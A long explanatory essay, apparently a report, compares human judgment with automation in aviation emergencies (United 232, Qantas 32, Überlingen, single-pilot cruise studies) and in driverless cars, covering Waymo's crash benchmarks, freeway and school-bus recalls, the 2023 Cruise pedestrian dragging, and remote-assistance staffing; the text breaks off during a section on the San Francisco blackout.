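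Dennis Fitch, a United DC-10 instructor, was travelling as a passenger and offered to help. He knew of a Japan Air Lines jumbo jet that had lost its hydraulics in 1985, had wondered whether a pilot could fly on the throttles alone, and had practised it in a simulator. Haynes gave him the throttles. The aircraft kept pulling to the right, so they made nearly all their turns that way and spiralled down towards Sioux City, Iowa.

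They reached the runway, but at about 215 knots, with no flaps, and descending at 1,620 feet a minute. About 100 feet up, the right wing dropped. The aircraft hit the ground, broke up and burned. The crash killed 111 people, or 112 counting a passenger who died a month later.

There is rarely evidence of what other pilots would have done, but in this case investigators put a group of qualified DC-10 pilots in a simulator with the same failure. Sarter and colleagues quote the NTSB's conclusions that the damaged aircraft "could not have been successfully landed on a runway" and that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations. An average crew might not have reached the airport.

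Haynes put luck first among the reasons anyone survived. The weather was clear and the land flat. Hospital and emergency staff were changing shifts, so twice the usual number were available, and 285 members of the National Guard happened to be on duty nearby.

Once people had worked out how to fly on thrust alone, engineers could automate it. In 1995, six years after Sioux City, NASA landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, using software that steered it with the engines. The pilot selected a direction and a rate of descent, and the computer moved the throttles in small, well-timed steps that people find very hard to make by hand. The engineers knew which failure they were preparing for, whereas the crew of flight 232 had about 45 minutes to work out how to control the plane.

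### Qantas flight 32

Damage can also give a crew too much information. On 4 November 2010 an engine on an Airbus A380 burst four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Debris cut through the left wing and damaged the fuel system, the hydraulics, the brakes and the controls of another engine. The electronic system that displays faults and the procedures for handling them began listing one fault after another. Sarter and colleagues count procedures for more than 50 failures. The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport and spent about 50 minutes working through the list.

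The system detected that the left wing was lighter than the right and instructed the crew to open valves and move fuel across. The second officer had gone into the cabin, looked out of a window and seen fuel pouring from the left wing. The crew reasoned that they would be pumping good fuel into a leaking tank, so they left the valves shut. The instruction was sensible for an ordinary imbalance but wrong for one caused by a leak.

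The computer that calculated landing distances could not find an answer either, because the aircraft was 50 tonnes over its maximum landing weight. The crew noticed that the calculation assumed a wet runway, but theirs was dry. When they corrected this, the computer gave a distance that left about 100 metres of runway to spare. For the approach, the captain set the two outer engines to equal thrust and controlled the speed with the one good inner engine, which would pull the nose sideways less. He stopped the aircraft 150 metres from the end of the runway. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

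The crew needed their machines throughout. They learned much of what they knew about the damage from the fault list, and without the computer they would have been guessing whether the runway was long enough. There were also five pilots in the cockpit, two of them there only to check the others.

A crew nine years earlier had handled a similar warning differently. Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night with fuel leaking from a broken line at the right engine. When the system reported a fuel imbalance, the pilots sent fuel from the good wing to the leaking side, where it drained away. Portuguese investigators found that the pilots had done this from memory and so missed the written checklist's caution about leaks. Both engines stopped. The crew glided for 19 minutes to an air base in the Azores and landed with no deaths. Many people remember the pilots as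 heroes, and they deserve that for the glide, but they had also lost some of the fuel they needed by transferring it.

### Fourteen rescued flights

Sarter and colleagues analysed 14 accidents from 1988 to 2018, including United 232, Air Transat 236 and both Qantas flights. They looked for flights that ended better than expected, and took most of them from an FAA collection of lessons learned and from the airmanship awards of an American pilots' union. Two researchers listed what each crew did beyond routine flying and checklists, sorted the actions by Rasmussen's levels, and checked each other's work.

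In the cases studied, crews helped mainly by adapting an existing rule to circumstances it did not fit or by inventing a solution. After an engine on a Southwest Airlines jet broke up in 2018, the captain landed with less flap than the checklist called for because she doubted she could control the aircraft otherwise. When a British Airways 777 lost thrust just short of Heathrow in 2008, the captain retracted the flaps slightly, which helped the aircraft glide a little further and clear an aerial array that would have damaged it more. In 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines captain with no working engines deliberately brushed the treetops to slow his descent into a field.

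Twelve of the 14 crews have at least one action in the knowledge category, but the category is broad. It includes using hand signals when the cockpit was too noisy for speech, photographing a broken engine, and breaking off a landing because the nose wheel was not down. It also includes the Qantas 72 captain's decision to fly by hand instead of using the second autopilot. The ATSB found that he did engage the second autopilot, for 15 seconds, and disconnected it because the procedure for unreliable airspeed required him to.

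In half of the 14 accidents, the crew had help from at least one additional pilot, who was usually there by chance. The Lion Air flight that landed safely would be another example. This weakens the case for citing these flights as proof of what an ordinary crew of two can do.

The main objection is that the researchers chose these flights for their outcome. If crews improvised in a hundred emergencies and succeeded in ten, a study of only those ten would suggest that improvising saves lives. The other 90 would be in accident files, probably attributed to pilot error. Sarter and colleagues also left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis because they were looking for positive contributions. One of their 14 cases is an American Airlines flight whose engine caught fire in 2007. The NTSB found that the crew had prolonged the fire by interrupting an emergency checklist to do things that could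 have waited.

The researchers made some attempt to answer this objection by comparing three of the successes with two failures. In all five cases an airliner lost the use of both engines.

| Flight | Cause | Height when the engines stopped | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 (1988) | Heavy rain and hail | 16,500 feet | None of 45 |
| SAS 751 (1991) | Ice from the wings | About 3,000 feet | None of 129 |
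| Air Transat 236 (2001) | Fuel leak | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | None of 306 |
| Tuninter 1153 (2005) | Wrong gauges hid that the fuel was running out | 23,000 and 22,000 feet | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 (2015) | One engine failed and the crew shut down the other | About 1,500 feet | 43 of 58 |

Sarter and colleagues conclude that the successful crews communicated well and stayed calm, while the others were confused or panicked. They may be right, but they knew how each flight had ended when they judged the crews, and the flights differed in many other ways. Air traffic controllers had happened to send Air Transat 236 about 60 miles south of its planned route, which put the Azores within gliding range. The Tuninter aircraft came down 23 nautical miles short of Palermo. Of these flights, TransAsia 235 is the strongest evidence against relying on pilots, because the crew shut down its only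 working engine.

Flights that lost all their hydraulics allow a comparison that isn't limited to successes. In 1985 the crew of a Japan Air Lines 747 also steered with their engines for about half an hour, but the plane had lost most of its tail fin and was flying among mountains, and 520 of the 524 people on board died. In 2003 a missile disabled the hydraulics of a cargo Airbus leaving Baghdad, and its crew of three landed it using only engine thrust, with no injuries. All three crews improvised similarly, and most of the difference in outcome came from the damage, the terrain and luck. But it is hard to see how anyone would have survived without a crew or software of the kind NASA later built.

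### Überlingen

A list of rescued flights also leaves out flights on which people disregarded correct instructions from a machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The two systems track each other by radio and coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

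The Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken part of his radar equipment and the main telephone lines out of service. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS alerts instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his own instruction and the pilot's crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

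TCAS had better information than the controller. It measured the distance between the aircraft directly and had data on what the other crew was being told to do. The controller did not know that TCAS had intervened or that the cargo aircraft was descending. But to the Tupolev's crew, he must have seemed like the kind of independent evidence that would reveal a faulty machine, because he was a trained person with a radar screen and he sounded certain.

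If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have passed safely. They would also have missed each other if neither crew had obeyed it, because the cargo aircraft would have stayed about 1,000 feet above the Tupolev. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller. In 2004, German investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory about which to follow. Pilots must now follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule deliberately removes the pilot's discretion in this one situation, apart from that exception, because TCAS has better data and there is no time for discussion.

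### One pilot in the cruise

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that each can rest while two others fly. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting a crew of two take turns, with one flying the cruise alone while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked outside researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments.

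In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that flying with one pilot at the controls cannot yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two; equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They give several reasons, and the most basic is that a lone pilot may become incapacitated. A simulation study suggested that a colleague notices this in about 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is confused or drowsy but still conscious. Software that looks for unusual inputs is of little use in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time.

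Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cite American records from the 1980s in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, the companion study of flights with only one pilot on board. On scheduled airlines, there were 51 cases in which one pilot became incapacitated and the other landed safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all with a single pilot on board. The contrast probably exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot, since charter aircraft were smaller and less automated, and a lone pilot who fell ill and recovered may never have entered the accident records.

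A lone pilot also has nobody to check his work. In one simulator session, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a medical diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot came back. Sarter and colleagues describe earlier simulator work in which the airspeed instruments disagreed. Among two-pilot crews, 67 percent spotted the warning light before a louder alarm sounded, compared with 56 percent when one of the pilots had been resting and 33 percent of pilots on their own.

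Waking the second pilot only partly solves the problem. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and pilots are poor judges of when it has worn off. The experimenters told the woken pilot to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews found the rule hard to keep. The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours, and the experimenters planned the solo period around a break of two and a half hours. A pilot who can't wait has to hand control to someone who has just woken up.

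These findings do not show that flying the cruise with one pilot is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so nobody could test them. The simulator groups were small. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise, though the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. But the burden was on those who wanted the change to prove it was safe, and they had not done so.

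In August 2025, three international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers took a paper to the UN's aviation body. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* cites the European conclusion and adds that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", which the researchers had not found. The federations have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, just as airlines have an interest in lower wage bills. But they also point out that junior pilots learn much of their work by sitting next to senior ones for whole flights, and the safety comparison leaves out this training.

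EASA accepted the result for present cockpit designs. It has turned to what it calls a "smart cockpit", which would take over some of the workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. It wants airlines to prove the equipment on ordinary two-pilot flights first. EASA still held this position in its account of the project in late 2026, which gave no date for considering a smaller crew again.

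## Driverless cars in ordinary and in exceptional traffic

The case for flying with one pilot during cruise still rests on simulator evidence. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, already runs cars without drivers, and they have covered enough miles to be compared directly with human drivers on the same streets. The cars do far better than people in ordinary traffic.

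Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024) and 93 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

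### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The figure for human drivers comes from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. For its own cars, it counts the crashes that NHTSA requires it to report.

Waymo counts only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate at which individual human drivers crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the total miles driven would make Waymo look almost twice as bad next to human drivers as it should.

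People crash more in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human benchmark by where its taxis drive. This matters because the serious-injury benchmark is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adjusts for those never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in these crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, and adding one would favour Waymo.

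Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't match its human benchmark to the hours its taxis work because the mileage data are yearly averages. Waymo doesn't match the age of the vehicles either. The human fleet includes many old cars without automatic emergency braking, so part of the gain may come from newer cars rather than from removing the driver. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because it has no good figure for the miles they drive.

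Waymo's researchers did most of this work, but they published the method in a peer-reviewed journal and released the list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculations. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of the industry, has long argued that deaths are so rare that the available mileage can't support claims about them. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, average drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a firm comparison.

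The serious-injury result is firmer, but it also rests on about three crashes. A count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be between 85 and 99 percent. Waymo also lists a crash's serious-injury status as "unknown" until it gets the police report. If three of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall, but only to 90 percent.

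Waymo's cars reduce some kinds of crashes much more than others. At junctions, they had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. For rear-end crashes that set off an airbag, the reduction was 41 percent. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the Waymo cars' injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'.

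Waymo's summary figures do not show which car hit the other. Its taxis were probably hit from behind in most cases, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. But taxis that brake unexpectedly would produce the same pattern.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen have also argued that a good average safety record is not enough. A fleet can prevent hundreds of injuries at junctions and still put one group, such as road workers or schoolchildren, at particular risk.

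### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had its most serious trouble with regulators on freeways, which the benchmark leaves out. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), was that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put avoiding some other freeway hazard first, or both.

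Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Recalling a driverless fleet means reporting a safety defect to NHTSA and usually updating the cars' software remotely. The June update improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall was the company's sixth, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

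Closed-lane incidents continued after the correction. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, when cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

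On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had followed the restrictions and corrections made after May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the places affected as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California.

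On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes. At the end of the month its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

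Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. People also drive into construction zones, where crashes kill roughly 900 people a year in the United States. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has said how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so nobody has shown that the cars do it more often per mile. The evidence that the cars are worse at avoiding closed lanes comes from the kind of mistake they made. Most people who miss a row of cones are drunk, distracted or going too fast, but seven Waymo cars drove through cones on one day when none of these causes applied.

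### Instructions from people

The officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that a patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead, where someone may be removing debris or dealing with a crash. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get by, until the police blocked the shoulder too.

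Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, and the first one confused him. Even without a rule for the situation, he slowed down and stayed behind, because an officer swerving across the road with the lights on obviously doesn't want anyone to overtake.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as the first, for a fault at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A human driver told to wait assumes the instruction still stands even if a passing lorry hides the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6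 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

Emergency scenes combine these difficulties, with blocked lanes, people on foot and vehicles parked at odd angles. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Both Waymo and its rival Cruise were running driverless cars in the city at the time. Waymo's June 2026 update was also meant to improve how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

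Some exceptional situations involve no instructions. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and slowed down without stopping. That led to another recall, which Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some set off again too early, even though a written rule with a clear signal should suit a machine.

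According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a conflict between two sensible aims. Waymo had designed the cars to stop for school buses and to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' behavior. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

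Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this fault and no collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a news report about a car that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that school districts counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a pupil was crossing. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had suspended operations at certain times, as the Austin district had requested.

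Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but cars kept passing school buses. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had been adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the work was complete. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

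Human drivers also fail to stop for school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January morning in Austin when six vehicles, five of them driven by humans, passed the same stopped bus. The other, a Waymo car, was the first vehicle to stop, and it drove on only after a remote assistance employee wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the company left those rates out of its report to NHTSA. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its cars do this more or less often than people.

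### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to establish what its car had done.

The Cruise robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before it hit her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It stopped after hitting her. If it had stayed there, the collision would have been attributed to the other driver.

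But the software's next action depended on what kind of collision it had registered. It had lost track of where the woman was and misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. An error about the car's own position also contributed. The taxi set off again with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

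Pulling over is good practice after a minor bump from the side, just as moving fuel across was good practice for an ordinary imbalance on the Qantas A380. In both cases the standard response was wrong because of a fact the system had not taken into account. A driver in the taxi would have seen a woman thrown in front of the bonnet, felt the impact, and not seen her get up. He would have concluded she was probably under the car, even if he had never been in such a crash. If unsure, he could have got out and looked.

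The software had been tracking the woman moments earlier, but it did not use this to work out where she must be now. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. That comparison assumes a driver who is decent as well as alert, and the human driver who hit her first did not stop.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, telling NHTSA that its cars might wrongly pull over after hitting a person who was low on the ground in front of them. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one reason the DMV gave was the company's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after a crash, that its car had dragged a person. Executives, not the software, were responsible for that failure to disclose. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business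 in December 2024.

### Why the same mistake happens many times

Written traffic rules cover most driving, but people often suspend them. A road crew closes a lane that is open on the map, or an officer waves cars through a red light. Hogan argues that driving is therefore a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. To obey an officer, a driver has to work out what she wants. If she is holding traffic back, a driver who understands why also knows not to use the shoulder, even though nobody has mentioned it. A car that lacks this understanding may treat the shoulder as a free path around an obstacle.

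The school-bus failures happened because the software gave the wrong rule priority, not because anyone had suspended a rule. It made the same kind of mistake when it put avoiding another hazard ahead of staying out of a construction zone. Knowing what a rule is for helps here too, because the reason not to block a bus is to let it continue its journey, and a bus that is loading children isn't ready to leave.

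Waymo's cars share their software, so one fault can make many of them fail in the same way. The seven cars in the Bay Area are a small example. The instruction not to block buses had caused no such trouble until the August 2025 release, when one change to the predictions put the fault into more than 3,000 cars.

A correction reaches the whole fleet too. Waymo updated all of those cars in 12 days, and any built later will start with the new software. Over many years, this may be the greatest advantage of driverless cars.

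A software update helps only if the correction is right, and in 2026 two important corrections were not enough. Cars still entered closed lanes after the June update and still passed school buses after the November 2025 update. Updates can also introduce faults, as the August release did.

The speed of correction also matters. The first known school-bus event linked to that release was on 22 September 2025, and the last car received the correction eight weeks later. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If a similar fault took as long to correct in a fleet of that size, about six and a half times as many cars could repeat it in the meantime.

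### What the test drivers prevented in 2019

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), an older study, estimates how many collisions a person in the driver's seat prevented, which none of these records shows. It covers about 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained test driver who could take over. The cars had 18 contacts with other road users or objects. The researchers estimated that there would have been another 29 if the test drivers had not stepped in, which means the drivers prevented an estimated 62 percent of the total.

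Waymo's engineers made that estimate by taking the moments when a driver had taken control and simulating what the car would have done otherwise, and how other road users would have responded. If the simulated car touched anyone or anything, they counted it as a contact that the driver had prevented.

Simulating what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over provides a comparison that most records of successful overrides lack, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation. If the simulated driver of the other car reacts too slowly, the test driver gets credit for a rescue that wasn't needed, and if he reacts too quickly, a real rescue isn't counted. Waymo checked some of its assumptions on closed courses. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a companion paper from 2020, gives the example of making sure that the real car brakes as hard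 as the simulated one. But closed-course tests can't establish how the other driver would have reacted.

The 62 percent figure should not be applied to today's cars. It describes 2019 software in one metropolitan area, and the contacts ranged from slight touches to serious crashes. Waymo has since changed the software many times and extended the service to denser cities. The test drivers were also trained for the job, though trained drivers can't prevent every crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a test driver on board. The same count is impossible for Waymo's taxis now because they have no driver on board to take over.

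Paoletto reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. If the company simulated what would have happened without each takeover by the specialist and published the results, regulators might be able to see how many closed lanes the cars would still have entered on their own.

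## The people who help driverless cars from a distance

A Waymo taxi has no driver, but its software can send a question to a person in an office. The cars in the company's crash record had this help available. Remote assistance keeps some human judgment in the system and costs much less than a driver in every car, because one person can help many cars in turn. That saving depends on the cars needing help at different times.

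### How a car gets an answer

Suppose a car reaches roadworks where the cones form an unusual pattern, and the software can't determine which lane they close. According to Waymo's *Fleet response*, the car sends a question to an agent and keeps using its own sensors while it waits. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the software has detected, and can rewind both. She usually just answers the question, but in harder cases she can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

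The software then checks the advice against the current scene and accepts, delays or rejects it. Aurora’s driverless trucks work in a similar way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. In a letter of the same date, Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

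Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool and takes a request from another car. The software sends some requests only as an extra check, when it is confident enough to proceed without help. According to Waymo, the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. After the Santa Monica collision with a child, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

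Tesla's remote staff can do more. They too respond to requests, and they can give advice, change the route or nudge the car forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

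### What the companies would not disclose

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies. His office published the results from their replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Its main finding was that none of the seven would disclose how often people intervene.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where the staff work |
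|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 (500 at worst) | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
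| Zoox | No | 333 at worst | United States |

Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to its staff in the United States. Markey's office also objects to the longer delay. At 30 mph a car travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That would matter a great deal to someone steering the car, but much less to someone answering a question, who takes seconds to look at the scene and reply. No federal standard limits the delay for either kind of work.

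The companies mostly said they withheld intervention figures to protect trade secrets. Waymo argued that the figures would show competitors how fast its engineering was progressing. May Mobility added that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. That concern is fair, since a company whose cars request help in every uncertain situation would look worse than one whose cars proceed without it. But a company could instead publish how often a remote worker's answer changed what the car did, and Waymo withheld that figure from its letter too.

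Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and its remote helper together are safe enough. Crash records measure the two together. But without the intervention figures, nobody outside the companies can compare the car with its helper to the car alone, or tell how much worse the car would do if the helpers were busy.

### When the person is wrong

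All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But before the Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, it sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove on.

Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The NTSB says the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. It is also unclear what the car would have done without the agent's answer, since other Waymo cars in Austin had set off too early.

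The software can reject an agent's advice, but this protects against some errors much better than others. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits. But if the software queries an agent because it cannot reliably tell whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The driving decision then depends on what the agent says. Koopman concludes that such an agent is doing part of the driving, even without touching a steering wheel. He also cites a case in which an agent supplied the colour of a traffic light, which ended in a mishap.

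When remote staff drive the car themselves, they can also make ordinary driving errors. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report in which a Tesla stopped on a dead-end street in Houston and the remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope, hitting a tree stump at 2 mph. Two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, also involved remote intervention. The speed limit keeps such crashes minor. Nobody has published an error rate for remote staff, so it is unclear how often these errors happen.

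### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, and gives its fleet size of 3,000 vehicles "for context". That is about one agent for every 43 cars. One could argue from this ratio that the cars must rarely need help.

The ratio shows that people aren't secretly driving the taxis, since no more than 70 of the 3,000 cars could have an agent's full attention at once. It puts only a loose limit on how often the cars request help. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour across the fleet. If all 70 agents gave one-minute answers nonstop, they could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or one for every six miles driven. With ten-second answers, they could handle about one per mile. The true rate is surely lower, because agents need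 time between requests and some of the 70 do other work, but the staffing figure doesn't show how much lower.

Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, but gives no numbers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026. The smaller share is good evidence of progress with obstacles, but it doesn't prove that the total number of remote interactions fell.

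Remote assistance would be far cheaper than a driver in every car, even if requests for help were fairly frequent. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) reached this conclusion in *Beyond Safety Drivers* with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They studied an ambitious version in which a car about to meet a difficulty sends many simulated versions of the difficulty to many people at once, and still found a remote centre substantially more efficient than drivers on board. The centre is more efficient because cars share its staff, whereas a driver on board is idle whenever his own car needs nothing.

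A team of remote operators sized for ordinary demand can be far too small in an emergency. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) estimates that 19,072 operators, working in shifts, would be enough for the United States if all its vehicles drove themselves. The estimate assumes one request for help per 397 hours of driving, a rate taken from Waymo's 2018 tests in California, and five minutes of help each time. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, Boston alone would require nearly eight times the national workforce.

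### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo had added this check as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller outages.

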